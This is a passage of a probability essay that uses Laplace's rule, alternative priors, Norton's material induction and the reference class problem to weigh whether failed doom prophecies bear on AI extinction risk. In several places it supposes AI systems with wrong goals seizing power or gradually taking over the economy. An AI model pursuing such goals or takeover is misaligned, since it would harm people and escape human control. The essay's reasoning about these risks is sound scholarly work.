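They disagree because the uniform prior gives the first trial an even chance of an earthquake, however long a trial is. Before the observations, Ada therefore gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2, while Byron's assumption about years implied only 1/11.

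As the periods get shorter, the answers approach a limit, and Sevilla and Erdil recommend using it. If an event has not happened in T years, then

probability that it does not happen in the next t years = 1 / (1 + t/T)

After ten quiet years, the chance of ten more is exactly one half, whatever unit of time is used. The same formula also follows from a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, which gives more credence to hypotheses that a short computer program can express.

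Both routes assume that the event will happen some day. Sevilla and Erdil point out that without this assumption, as the quiet period gets longer, Solomonoff induction gives more and more weight to the hypothesis that the event never happens. The assumption is harmless for earthquakes, but applying it to human extinction within any period that people care about takes for granted much of what the two sides dispute.

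The formula no longer depends on the unit, but it still depends on the start date. The table applies it to human extinction from any cause in the next ten years, though none of the figures is an estimate of the real risk.

| Start of the clock | Years survived by 2026 | Chance of extinction in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of our species | about 300,000 | 0.003% |
| First entry on Wikipedia's list, AD 66 | 1,960 | 0.5% |
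| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | 81 | 11% |
| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 71% |

The last row misuses the formula, because Sevilla and Erdil warn against applying it when the period observed is much shorter than the period forecast. They also expect it to do badly when there is good reason to think the event takes a long time to arrive, and that caution applies to the 11% as well. The 11% is close to Hubinger's figure but does not confirm his view, because the formula gives the same result for any event that has not happened since 1945, however implausible.

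Sevilla and Erdil refer readers to Tom Davidson for background knowledge of this kind. Davidson has used modified versions of Laplace's rule to forecast when advanced AI will arrive. His main objection to the rule is that it usually overestimates the chance of something that has never happened, because it gives the event a 50% chance in the first period. With a period of one year, it would have given nuclear war a 50% chance in 1950, the first year after two countries had the bomb. It would have given the Gherkin, a London office tower completed in 2003, the same chance of collapsing within a year. People at the time knew enough about wars and buildings to reject both figures, but the rule doesn't use that knowledge. The error shrinks as more years pass without the event, but it does not disappear.

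Davidson considers the choice of a starting date a less serious problem. The count of trials should start when the event becomes markedly more likely, as a tower's collapse does once the tower is built. Where no date stands out, he suggests trying several and averaging the results. Averaging the first three rows of the table gives almost 4%, nearly all of it from the 1945 row, so the result would depend heavily on which dates a person considered plausible enough to include.

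His remedy for the main problem is to replace 1/(N + 2) with

1 / (N + M + 2)

where N is the number of quiet periods and M is chosen so that the chance in the first period, roughly 1/M, is reasonable in the light of similar cases. If a nuclear war had about one chance in 50 in the first year, then after 73 years without one, the chance for the next year is 1/125, or 0.8%, instead of 1/75, or 1.3%. If N is much larger than M, the change hardly matters. Davidson is content to use Laplace's rule for how long Christianity will last, because its 2,000 years so far are the main evidence he has.

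Doom predictions may well be the opposite case. Suppose somebody thinks the first one deserved a chance of one in 1,000, so that M is 1,000. After 200 failures the formula gives 1/1,202, or 0.083%. That is about a sixth of Laplace's probability, but the failures have lowered this person's estimate only slightly, from 0.1%, because almost all of their doubt was there before any prediction had failed.

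### Four standard priors and the invented record

Several common priors differ only in how many imaginary results they add to the real ones. Laplace's uniform prior adds one success and one failure, so a record of 200 failures and no successes is treated as one success in 202 trials.

Jeffreys's prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), adds half a success and half a failure to the record. It puts more credence near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, wanted a rule that would give consistent answers on any scale. A prior that is uniform over probabilities is not uniform over odds, so claiming to know nothing about the odds would give a different answer from claiming to know nothing about the probability. On the invented record, Jeffreys's prior gives 0.5/201, or 0.25%. That is half of Laplace's figure, but the difference is small compared with the effect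 of counting traditions instead of predictions.

Haldane's prior adds nothing to the observed counts, so the probability is 0/200, or zero. This calculation isn't strictly valid. As Sevilla and Erdil note, the prior leaves no proper probability distribution when a record has no successes, because the total weight is infinite and can't be scaled to add up to 1. Under Cromwell's rule, people should also avoid a credence of zero here. Haldane's formula is a reasonable summary of a record that contains both outcomes, but a bad way to judge an event that has never happened.

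The remaining prior sets aside a share of credence for the possibility that this kind of prediction never comes true. Suppose that share is one half, and that the other half follows the uniform prior. Then:

1. If such predictions never come true, 200 failures in a row are certain, so their probability is 1.
2. If the chance of success could be anything from 0 to 1, the uniform prior gives 200 failures a probability of 1/201.
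3. The two possibilities started level. After the failures, the odds are 201 to 1 in favour of "never", which leaves the alternative a credence of 1/202.
4. If the alternative is true, the next prediction has a chance of 1/202, by Laplace's rule.
5. Multiplying these gives 1/202 × 1/202, which is 1/40,804, or about 0.0025%.

Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch wanted a prior of this sort because of Broad's result about general laws. Physicists believe laws such as gravitation after a limited number of observations, and Wrinch and Jeffreys thought a theory of scientific inference should explain why this is reasonable. They concluded that a simple law must start with a probability well above zero. "Doom predictions never come true" is a very simple law, and if it starts with a probability of 50%, 200 failed predictions raise that to 99.5%.

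This prior also avoids an odd consequence of Laplace's rule, which gives a 50% chance that at least one of the next 201 predictions comes true. Putting half the prior credence on "never" lowers that chance to about 0.25%, and it stays below 0.5% however many more predictions people make.

The table compares these priors, and Davidson's approach with a starting chance of one in 1,000, for the three ways of counting.

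| Prior | 200 failures | 20 failures | 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Laplace) | 0.50% | 4.5% | 20% |
| Jeffreys | 0.25% | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Haldane | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half on "never", half uniform | 0.0025% | 0.2% | 4% |
| First prediction at 1 in 1,000 | 0.083% | 0.098% | 0.1% |

The number of trials counted matters a great deal to people who start with one of the open-minded priors, but very little to someone who starts at one in 1,000. That person can accept that only three cases are comparable and still reach almost the same estimate.

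The order of the last two rows reverses as failures accumulate. Before any record, the prior with half its weight on "never" gives the first doom prediction a 25% chance, 250 times the one in 1,000 in the row below. After 200 failures, it gives about a thirtieth of the figure below it. Under the first prior, each failure is evidence that doom predictions never come true. The other prior gives that possibility no weight, so failures only somewhat lower an estimate that was already low.

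The result also depends on the prior probability given to "never". If it is 10% instead of 50%, the probability after 200 failures is 0.021%, and if it is 1%, the probability is 0.16%. So even a small initial credence in the law makes a long record much more reassuring than it would be under Laplace's rule. But the calculation works only if the new prediction falls under the same law as the old ones. An unbeliever might give 50% or far more to the law that prophecies of the Second Coming never come true, and still see no reason to apply it to a claim about machines.

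### What more evidence could settle

Historical research could settle a good part of the disagreement about the count. Historians can find out whether a prediction was ever made, whether its author meant the end of the world, and whether two prophets worked from the same text. The dataset the forum writer wanted would do this for technology. Researchers could also partly measure how much Y2K repairs achieved, for example by comparing organisations that did a lot of repair work with similar ones that did little. Such findings might not produce an agreed number, but they could show that 200 is far too many for a given list, or that three is too few.

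The record is also some evidence about which prior to use. The uniform prior gave 200 failures in a row a probability of 0.5%, and Jeffreys's gave them about 4%. The prior with half its weight on "never" gave them 50%, so the failures favour it over the uniform prior by a Bayes factor of 101. Anyone who was undecided between those two should now have largely abandoned the uniform prior, along with its 0.5% probability that the next prediction comes true. This agrees with Davidson's objection that Laplace's rule assigns too high a probability to events that have never happened.

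The record does little to distinguish between priors that made failure likely from the start. The 200 failures had a probability of 83% under the prior that started at one in 1,000 and 50% under the one that allows for "never", a difference of only a factor of 1.7. Another 200 failures would not help much, because they would have a probability of 86% under the first prior and 99.8% under the second, a factor of about 1.2 in the opposite direction. After 400 failed predictions, two people who began with these priors would each have good grounds to keep their own, even though their probabilities for the next prediction would differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

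For ordinary dangers, the methods disagree less once the event has happened a few times. Sevilla and Erdil calculate the chance that Chile will go seven and a half years without an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more. From only the three latest such earthquakes, their method gives 38% and Laplace's rule, applied to months, gives 24%. From 14 earthquakes since 1906, their method gives 44% and Laplace's rule, applied to years, gives 40%. They expect the methods to agree fairly well after about three events. Nobody will ever have a record of even one human extinction, so the choice between "never" and "very rarely" has to rest on what people know about how a disaster could happen.

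## Whether past failures bear on a claim with a different mechanism

Most of the failed predictions on Wikipedia's list are religious. Miller's followers expected the world to end in 1844 because they believed the Bible contained the date and that God would keep to it. A large asteroid could hit the Earth, or an engineered virus or an AI system could kill people, whether or not they had read the Bible correctly.

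An obvious objection to the argument from failed predictions is that the failure of an old prediction seems to be no evidence against a new one with a quite different mechanism. A prediction's mechanism is the chain of causes that would lead to the disaster. For example, the failure of the prediction that Christ would return on 22 October 1844 is no reason to think asteroids are less dangerous.

People who rely on the record of failed predictions can answer that a new prediction still has something in common with them, since humans made them all. Whether that is enough to make the past failures relevant depends on what makes one case evidence about another.

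### Norton's material theory of induction

A chemist who finds that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C can safely conclude that all bismuth does, but the same inference would be unsafe for wax if a few samples melted at 91°C. Both inferences go from some samples to all of them, so their form cannot explain the difference. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, explains it with a fact about chemistry. Samples of the same element generally share physical properties, whereas "wax" names various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

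Norton holds that every inference from past cases depends on background facts like this one, a view he sums up as "All induction is local". A general principle, such as that nature is uniform, cannot replace these facts, because nature is uniform only in some respects, and saying which means listing particular facts. The facts also limit the inference. Sulphur, for example, takes several forms with different melting points, so a chemist who knows this will generalize more cautiously about sulphur than about bismuth.

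"Doom prediction" seems to cover a mix of different things, as "wax" does, rather than a single kind of thing, as "bismuth" does. It includes calculations from scripture, messages on eggs, population models and worries about machine learning. Anyone who infers that AI is safe because Miller's prediction failed has to name a fact that connects the two.

Counting cases without regard to their causes can even rank risks in the wrong order. Norton considers whether Laplace's rule could apply to waking up in the morning. A man of 20 has woken up about 7,300 times, so the rule would give him about a 1 in 7,300 chance of dying before tomorrow morning. A woman of 100 has woken up about 36,500 times, so her chance would be about 1 in 36,500. Norton calculates from American mortality tables that the actual chances are about 1 in 311,000 for him and 1 in 1,000 for her. Because she has woken up more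 often, the rule would put her risk at a fifth of his, when it is about 300 times as high.

A fact about the world could connect old predictions with new ones. Perhaps humanity is very hard to wipe out, because people live on every continent and in very different ways. That would count against extinction by almost any mechanism. But failed prophecies are poor evidence that humanity is this resilient, because the disasters they predicted never began. Disasters that did happen, such as the Black Death, are much better evidence of what humanity can survive.

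Past failures could also bear on a claim with a different mechanism because of a fact about people, such as a habit of expecting doom whatever the evidence. The most serious arguments for counting past failures against a new prediction rely on some version of this.

People who fear AI often compare it with the atomic bomb, or point out that humans have driven less intelligent species to extinction. On Norton's theory, these comparisons are no better evidence than Miller's failure until somebody shows that AI is like the earlier cases in the respects that mattered.

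Norton's book *The Material Theory of Induction* applies the theory to arguments from resemblance. In 1936 the logician George Joyce described these as inferring that if one thing has a property, another thing that resembles it has the property too. An example is the argument that the prediction about AI is false because Miller's prediction was false and both announce the end of the world. Joyce accepted such arguments only if the resemblance and the property are causally connected. Here, announcing the end of the world would have to be causally connected to being false.

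Even a plausible connection between two cases does not guarantee that an inference from one to the other is right. Galileo saw shadows on the moon that behaved like mountain shadows on Earth, and rightly concluded that the moon has mountains. The moon also has depressions that look like seas, but they contain no water. People had to learn more about the moon to know which resemblance to trust.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees with Norton that no universal rule separates good arguments by analogy from bad ones. But he objects that scientists often have to use such arguments before they know the connecting fact, which they may discover only at the end of the inquiry. He prefers two looser tests. Whoever makes the comparison should say clearly how the shared feature was connected with the outcome in the old case, and nothing about the new case should break that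 connection.

Bartha's tests are helpful here because they can be applied before anyone knows whether AI is dangerous. If Miller's prediction failed because the Bible does not contain the date of the end of the world, its failure does not count against the predictions of AI researchers, who do not get their dates from the Bible. But if it failed because people who expect the end can find signs of it in almost any material, its failure might count against the researchers' predictions, because a researcher could find such signs in a graph.

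### The reference class problem

Any claim belongs to many groups of claims, and the share that came true differs from group to group. The claim that AI will kill everyone is both a doom prediction and a warning about the risks of a technology. The rule of succession gives the next claim a 0.5% chance of coming true if it follows the 200 invented doom predictions, and a 58% chance if it follows Mazur's 31 real warnings about technology and health. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such groups the reference class problem.

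Alan Hájek divides the reference class problem into two problems in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007). The metaphysical one is what the probability of the claim is. Hájek thinks this problem dissolves once we recognise that every probability is conditional on something. The probability that a claim is true given that it is a doom prediction can differ, without contradiction, from the probability that it is true given that it is a warning about technology.

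The other problem is which of these probabilities should guide a person's beliefs. Hájek concedes that this problem remains, and argues that it affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions. So people who judge AI doom by the record of failed doom predictions cannot defend that choice just by pointing out that AI doom is also a doom prediction.

They don't have to choose between counting the record in full and ignoring it, however. Let w be the credence that the new claim has the same chance of coming true as the claims in the record. Let m be the credence that the new claim deserves if it does not. Then

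credence in the new claim = w × record-based figure + (1 − w) × m

The chance estimated from the record depends on the prior. A Beta(1, 9) prior, which is more moderate than Laplace's, adds one imaginary success and nine imaginary failures to the record, so the first prediction gets a 10% chance of coming true. After 200 failures, the chance is 1/210, or 0.48%.

Suppose that m is also 10%. Before any prediction had failed, the new claim would then have had a 10% chance whatever the value of w, so any difference from 10% is due to the record. If w is 0.5, the credence after 200 failures is

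0.5 × 0.48% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.2%

If w is 0.9, it is

0.9 × 0.48% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.4%

The table gives illustrative results for records of other lengths.

| w | No failures | 20 failures | 200 failures | 2,000 failures | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 6.7% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 4.0% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 3.4% | 0.57% | 0.15% | 0.1% |
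| 1 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.48% | 0.05% | 0 |

More failures shrink only the first term of the sum, so the credence cannot fall below (1 − w) × m no matter how many accumulate. The failures also do not raise w, because a run of failures among the old predictions is equally probable whether or not the new claim belongs with them.

Counting past failures is not enough to dismiss AI doom. If m, the chance that the claim is true given that it does not belong with the failed predictions, is 10%, then anyone who gives the claim less than one chance in 1,000 overall must be more than 99% sure that it does belong with them. That confidence has to come from knowing what the claims have in common.

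The model doesn't support alarm, though. A different mechanism is a reason to use m, and m may be tiny. Someone whose knowledge of computers justifies an m of 0.1% would raise their credence by giving the record more weight, because the record's 0.48% is higher. The formula has the same form as the one for the turkey, where the causes of the old record might have changed, and in both cases the result depends mainly on a number that nobody can get from the record.

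Failed predictions can lower m if they are about the same mechanism as the new claim. For example, if many people had predicted that AI systems of a certain ability would try to seize power, and such systems had arrived and had not tried to, that record would bear directly on the new claim.

### The replies to Briggs

Briggs counted only claims that a god-like creature is coming and that people will flourish or perish depending on how they prepare. Before he had spelled this out, one commenter on his post answered with three warnings that somebody might have dismissed by the same reasoning:

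- In 1942 a physicist says that atomic weapons are coming, in 10 years or perhaps 100, and that humanity might go extinct if it does not prepare.
- In January 2020 a doctor cannot say how deadly a new disease is, but warns that it could kill millions unless the authorities lock down a whole province.
- In 1519 a scout tells the Aztecs that pale strangers have landed in giant boats, and a few priests think a god may have returned. The priests have always been wrong before, so the ruler ignores the news, and the strangers soon destroy the empire.

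The physicist was right that the atomic bomb would arrive, but humanity has not gone extinct. The pandemic killed millions of people but left billions alive. The Aztec example comes closest to a doom prediction that came true, because a whole society fell to a small group with better weapons. But the commenter picked all three cases knowing how they ended, so the cases show that such warnings can be right but can't be used to estimate how often they are.

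The priests' record gave the ruler good reason to doubt that the strangers were gods, but no reason to doubt that there were boats, since the scout had seen them. When someone describes a real danger in terms of an old, discredited story, listeners who reject the story may overlook the danger.

Briggs replied with his narrower definition, which excludes the bomb and the virus because neither is a god-like creature. Another commenter thought the Aztec case fitted even this definition surprisingly well, at least the part about perishing. The commenter could think of hardly any cases in which good preparation had led to something like heaven on earth. The closest they could find was Matthew Perry's American naval expedition, which forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s.

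The Aztec case belongs in the record only if "god-like" means overwhelmingly powerful rather than divine. Including it makes the record one success in 201 cases, and with the Beta(1, 9) prior, the next claim's chance of being true rises from 0.48% to 0.95%. That is still low, so Briggs could accept the example and keep most of his argument.

The commenters were more successful when they questioned whether AI fits the definition. In the usual story of a messiah, believers know what the god wants. People who worry about AI fear that engineers will build something powerful without knowing what it wants, which is more like the story of a sorcerer who summons a demon. Another commenter imagined that anyone could already pray to the approaching god and get real benefits, that companies had made billions from industrialised prayer, and that the prayers worked better every year. In that case, the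 god's approach would deserve to be taken very seriously.

This is a good argument for a lower w. People can observe the first part of the AI mechanism, a machine that keeps getting more capable, and Miller had nothing comparable. The argument does not settle m, because a machine can be capable without being deadly.

Briggs's definition groups claims by the shape of their story, not their mechanism. Another reader made the same point by rewriting his parable as an environmental warning, with disaster if people do not change their ways and harmony if they do. The rewritten version fits well enough, but few people would take that as a strong reason to doubt climate science. A story's shape is evidence against it only if stories of that shape tend to arise without good evidence.

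### Technologies that people are said to have feared

Earlier fears of technology would be better precedents than prophecies are, if people had really expected technology to end the world. A forum writer examined several examples that critics of AI safety use, including the panics over trains and electricity, and asked whether anyone credible had expected each technology to destroy the world. The writer searched the web by keyword and discussed electricity at length with the AI model Claude.

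| Technology | What people feared | What experts thought |
|---|---|---|
| Trains | Speed and jolting would drive passengers mad | Some doctors shared the fear |
| Electricity | Wires and alternating current would kill people | Thomas Edison warned against alternating current, but had invested in the rival system |
| Large Hadron Collider | A black hole would swallow the Earth | Physicists agreed that there was no danger |
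| Y2K bug | Banks, power grids and weapons systems would fail | Programmers knew of a real fault and how to repair it |
| Nuclear power | Reactors would cause disasters | Scientists mostly thought that the public exaggerated the risk |

Among these, the writer found a clear fear that the world would end only in the case of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it, citing his minor in physics and career in nuclear medicine as credentials. CERN responded that the collider was safe, and leading physicists supported its statement. The writer concludes that in every case, either experts were mostly unworried about the world ending or hardly anyone expected it. By contrast, many AI experts consider extinction a serious danger.

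If this is right, trains and electricity should come off the list of failed doom predictions, and the collider is a poor match for AI. The writer's account of the Y2K bug supports the same conclusion. By the end of 1999, governments were fairly confident that nothing terrible would happen, because the repair was simple in principle. Programmers had to store the year with four digits instead of two. Nobody has a similarly simple repair for an AI system with the wrong goals.

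The survey has clear weaknesses. Its writer already believed that AI is dangerous and predicted the result before looking. The search was not exhaustive, as the writer admits, and a keyword search could easily miss an obscure pamphlet from the 1840s. Most importantly, the survey leaves out nuclear weapons because they are a real danger that still exists. That is reasonable, but nuclear weapons are the case in which eminent scientists did warn of the end of the world, so excluding them makes the warnings about AI look more unusual than they are.

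The writer also looked for failed predictions about AI itself, the ones that could lower m. One group of protesters had reportedly said that any AI model trained with more than a certain amount of computation could cause extinction, and later removed the statement from its website. A think tank had proposed strict rules for models that turned out to be harmless, but the writer argues that a call for caution is not a prediction. The distinction is fair, though it makes people who call for caution very hard to prove wrong. To the writer's credit, he or she accepts that if no AI capable of disempowering humanity has appeared within ten years, it will be fair to say that the AI safety community cried wolf.

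### The coffee comparison

Some critics of AI doom predictions cite precedents that had nothing to do with the end of the world. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI doom with old fears about coffee, as did a long Twitter thread. The argument is that people worried about coffee and it turned out to be fine, so AI will be fine too.

Alexander replies that past false alarms are evidence of almost nothing, because everybody already knew that people sometimes worry needlessly. He parodies the argument by reasoning that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a fish.

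How the speaker found the example also matters. Suppose we want to know whether 90% of fears about new things are groundless or only 10%. Someone who looks for a groundless fear will find one in either case, so the example has a Bayes factor of 1. If they had instead drawn a fear at random from a complete list and it had proved groundless, the factor would be 9. Even then, we would have learned only about fears in general and would still need a value for w.

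Alexander admits he once liked an argument with the same fault. The computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of a way to produce one. But one mistaken denial does not show that superintelligence is possible. Rutherford's mistake and the coffee scare can each refute complete certainty, but few people are completely certain.

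A defender might say that coffee is only a reminder of a long list of needless panics. Alexander answers with a list of dangers that people took too lightly, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. A useful rule from either list would require counting both kinds of mistake, which he thinks nobody has done and perhaps nobody could. Mazur's study is a small start, and slightly more than half of the warnings it covered proved valid.

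Coffee is also a bad example of a needless fear. Kings worried that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and revolutionaries did meet in them. In October 2025, the blogger algon33 extended this point to other popular examples of needless fears in *The doomers were right*. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make people worse at reciting long poems from memory. The blogger also blames television and the internet for destroying people's ability to read complex works, but offers no evidence for this claim, which would be much harder to establish.

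None of these warnings was about human extinction, so none counts as a successful doom prediction. They are more useful as evidence of how warnings go wrong. According to algon33, people often foresaw a real effect but exaggerated it. Coffee houses did some harm to the social order, but less than people had feared, and they also had large benefits. A reader who expects AI to follow this pattern would predict real harm but doubt extinction. That is a reason to look hardest at the last step of an argument for doom, from great harm to everyone's death.

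### The argument from a common origin

The best reply to the objection about mechanisms is that doom predictions have the same cause, even though divine judgment, famine and AI would kill people in different ways. If people are always ready to believe that the end is near, they will find a comet, a scripture or a computer model to justify the belief, and the differences between these hardly matter.

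One version of this argument traces the fear of AI to religion. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by a student of philosophy and religious studies, relies on the work of scholar Robert Geraci. Early Jews and Christians expected God to end history, create a new world and give people glorified bodies. According to Geraci, popular books on robots and AI promise a similar future, in which people upload their minds into machines and live in perfect virtual bodies. In these books, evolution guarantees this future instead of God.

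The student proposes that supporters of any new doom prediction should say how it differs from earlier ones and why the difference makes it more credible. Climate science passes this test, because all 17 climate models in one review of work from 1970 to 2000 correctly predicted warming, and ten also got the rate about right. AI research fails it, in the student's view, because people in the field have so often promised too much. Japan, for example, put $850 million into its Fifth Generation computer project, which began in 1981 and ended in disappointment in 1992.

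The test is sensible, but the student applies it unevenly. The climate models' success in predicting warming does not test the claim that warming will be an apocalypse. The old failures in AI were failures to build clever machines, and they look less damaging now that AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The religious parallel is closest for the hopeful part of the story, eternal life in a new body. A person can fear that a machine with the wrong goals will kill everyone without expecting to live on inside one.

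The student is 95% sure that the parallel exists, but unsure how much it should lower the claims' credibility. A commenter on Briggs's post suggests a milder effect, that familiar stories distort how people picture a real danger. People who grew up with stories of a single returning god may imagine a single all-powerful AI, and pay too little attention to the danger of many systems gradually taking over the economy. Briggs later wrote that people from cultures with such stories may use them to express their hopes and fears about AI.

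Palladium's essay offers a different version, based on a modern public demand for predictions of technological doom. Its best evidence is that people stay afraid even when the supposed mechanism changes. After 1950 people feared that fallout from a nuclear war would kill everyone. That fear faded, and in the 1980s people feared nuclear winter instead. Fear of global warming similarly replaced fear of pollution. Ehrlich, who had predicted mass starvation from overpopulation, later helped lead the campaign about nuclear winter. If people keep a conclusion but replace their reasons for it, the original reasons were probably not what convinced them.

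Some of these changes in public opinion would have happened even if people had been following the evidence. Nuclear weapons are dangerous, and scientists who study them may rule out one effect and then discover another. Pollution became less frightening partly because rich countries made industry clean up its waste, as Palladium itself reports.

Palladium's version also gives little support to people who cite the long list of prophecies. The essay says Christian movements like Miller's are only loosely comparable to predictions of technological doom, because those movements expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia. It also says popular fear of technological doom began only after the First World War. If so, the relevant record before AI has about six entries, from new weapons in general to global warming.

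Counting all six predictions as failures is generous, since the dangers from nuclear weapons and global warming remain. Even with all six counted, the Beta(1, 9) prior gives a record-based figure of 1/16, or 6.3%. With w at 0.9 and m at 10%, the credence in the new claim is 6.6%, compared with 1.4% for a record of 200. To keep the 1.4% figure, a person would need a common origin that covers both Miller and the nuclear physicists, which is harder to show.

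Even strong evidence that the old and new predictions had a common origin would count mainly against the forecasters. A habit of predicting doom could explain why people made both, but it would not follow that both were equally likely to be true.

The arithmetic of warnings leads to the same conclusion. In the earlier example, forecasters warned 90% of the time before a disaster and 9% of the time otherwise, and a warning raised a listener's credence from 1% to 9%. Now suppose the listener comes to think it 80% likely that forecasters act out of habit and warn 90% of the time in any case. The chance of a warning when there is no danger becomes

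0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 9% = 73.8%

The Bayes factor falls to 1.2, so the warning raises the credence only from 1% to 1.2%. If the habit were certain, the credence would stay at 1%.

A common origin for past and new warnings can still matter a lot to people who based their estimate on the warnings. Anyone who gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone only because worried experts do should lower that estimate a lot on learning that the experts would have worried regardless. Someone who reached 10% by studying AI systems has less reason to change, but should check whether the same habit of worrying influenced how they read the evidence.

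Palladium's essay also gives some reason to distrust the arguments, because it describes a mistake they share. In each case, according to the essay, people went from the claim that a disaster is possible in principle to the claim that it is coming soon, and filled the gap with assumptions and graphs. A reader who finds the same gap in an argument about AI should give that argument a lower Bayes factor. The gap in arguments about famine is only a reason to check whether the AI argument has it too.

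None of this makes the event improbable. An appetite for alarm is only one habit that could affect people's judgment. Alexander points out that people are just as well known for ignoring problems that are frightening or expensive to fix. Someone who corrects only for needless alarm may end up further from the truth.

### What evidence would show a common origin

If one habit lies behind many of these fears, the same people should tend to hold several of them. Ehrlich is a striking example, but one example is weak evidence because it is easy to find. Researchers could check what share of the people who now warn about AI had earlier endorsed other failed predictions of doom, and compare it with the share among colleagues of the same age and field who do not warn about AI. One commenter on Briggs's post had the impression that an unusual number of leading effective altruists used to be religious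 fundamentalists or had taken other strange ideas seriously, but a proper count would be better evidence.

A fear based on evidence should fade when the evidence weakens. Palladium says that smoke from the burning oil wells of the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as the theory of nuclear winter had predicted, but it attributes the public's loss of interest mostly to the end of the Cold War and to campaigners no longer raising the subject. Fear of AI spread after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, but the release was both publicity and evidence that AI had improved, so the timing doesn't show which of them caused the fear. A long slowdown in AI progress would be a better test. If the alarm continued unchanged, habit would be the more likely cause.

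The religious version of the argument predicts that people who grew up without Jewish or Christian stories of the end of the world will be less inclined to fear AI than equally informed people who grew up with them. A commenter from a Chinese family told Briggs that the religious tendencies he described felt alien. If researchers who grew up without those stories estimated the risk from AI to be as high as other researchers do, the fear would probably not depend on the stories. The comparison would be difficult, though, because researchers everywhere read many of the same papers.

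A theory of public demand should also predict which fears will catch on. Palladium notes that engineered pandemics and self-copying nanomachines never caused as much public anxiety as nuclear war or global warming. It suggests this is partly because they do not fit the story of an industrial civilisation destroying itself through pride. That may be right, but AI also fits the story only if one chooses to tell it that way. The theory would be more convincing if it correctly predicted which of several new dangers would alarm the public, regardless of the evidence for each.

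Physics may offer the most useful comparison for warnings from experts. When members of the public feared that a particle collider would make a black hole, physicists did not join in, so a general human appetite for alarm cannot explain why so many AI researchers are worried about their own field. But physicists have also spread false alarms. In 1950 Szilard popularised the idea of bombs that would leave lethal fallout for years, and many people came to believe that a war could poison the whole Earth. According to Palladium, the weather would have spread the fallout far too unevenly for that. Historians could compare how the physicists and the AI researchers reached their conclusions, especially how much each group relied on steps that other scientists had been able to test.

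## How much specific evidence it takes to outweigh the record

Suppose a reader accepts that the failed predictions bear on AI and starts from the 0.5% that Laplace's rule gives after 200 of them. To bring the reader up to 10%, the lowest probability Hubinger gives for extinction by AI within a decade, Bayes' rule implies that the evidence about AI would have to be about 22 times as likely if that extinction is coming as if it isn't.

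The starting credence is 1/202, or odds of 1 to 201, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The Bayes factor needed is the second divided by the first:

(1/9) ÷ (1/201) = 201/9 ≈ 22

Someone who began with half their credence on "never" starts from 1/40,804, or about 0.0025%, and needs a factor of 40,803/9, or about 4,500. The table adds two of the other starting points from the invented record.

| Starting credence | Factor to reach 1% | Factor to reach 10% | Factor to reach 50% |
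|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% (20 traditions, uniform prior) | already above | 2.3 | 21 |
| 0.5% (200 predictions, uniform prior) | 2 | 22 | 201 |
| 0.083% (first prediction at 1 in 1,000) | 12 | 133 | 1,201 |
| 0.0025% (half on "never") | 412 | 4,534 | 40,803 |

A factor of 22 is not very large, because two independent pieces of evidence would supply it if each were five times as likely in a world heading for doom as in a safe one. A factor of 4,500 would take six such pieces.

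Evidence can be at most 100% probable if the claim is true, so a large factor requires evidence that rarely turns up when the claim is false. A factor of 22 requires evidence that turns up for at most one in 22 false claims, and a factor of 4,500 requires evidence that turns up for at most one in 4,500.

### A lottery result in a newspaper

Ordinary evidence can overcome a much lower prior than any of these. In a lottery that draws six numbers from 49, each combination has one chance in 13,983,816 of winning, yet readers rightly believe a newspaper that prints the winning combination.

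Suppose the paper gets the result wrong once in 100 draws, and that a misprint is equally likely to be any of the wrong combinations. If the printed combination won, the probability of the report was 99%. If another one won, the paper had to make a mistake and print exactly these six numbers, which has a probability of 1% × 1/13,983,815. The Bayes factor is therefore nearly 1.4 billion, which raises the reader's credence that this combination won from one in 14 million to 99%.

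So a prior of one in 40,804 is no reason to ignore evidence. But an argument about the future is much weaker evidence than the newspaper's report. The report is based on a draw that somebody saw, and anyone can check how often newspapers are wrong by comparing old issues with official results. Nobody has seen the outcome of building superintelligence, so an argument about it has to start from present facts, and every step has to be right.

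People who reason badly about the future also conclude fairly often that the world will end, whereas a misprinted lottery result could be any of 14 million combinations. In this respect an argument for doom is more like a stranger's claim to have won the jackpot. If one loser in 10,000 would make the same claim as a joke or a fraud, hearing it multiplies the odds of a win by at most 10,000, and the listener's credence rises from 1 in 14 million to only about 0.07%.

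### When persuasive arguments for false claims are common

Most people cannot check every step of an argument about AI. They can notice only that they find it convincing, or that they cannot see what is wrong with it. Suppose a reader is convinced by 90% of the arguments for true doom claims and 30% of the arguments for false ones. Being convinced then has a Bayes factor of 3, which raises a credence from 0.5% to 1.5%. For a factor of 22, the reader would have to be convinced by only about 4% of the arguments for false claims, and for a factor of 4,500, by only one in 5,000.

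Few people can be that hard to fool, partly because weak arguments rarely reach them. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 false doom claims come with an argument that would convince a typical reader. If those 20 become books and podcasts and people forget the other 980, almost every doom argument the reader hears will be convincing, even though all the claims are false.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to allow for flaws that nobody has noticed. They were thinking mainly of reassuring calculations, such as those about the safety of particle colliders. A report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion gives that chance only on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. The full probability is

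P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

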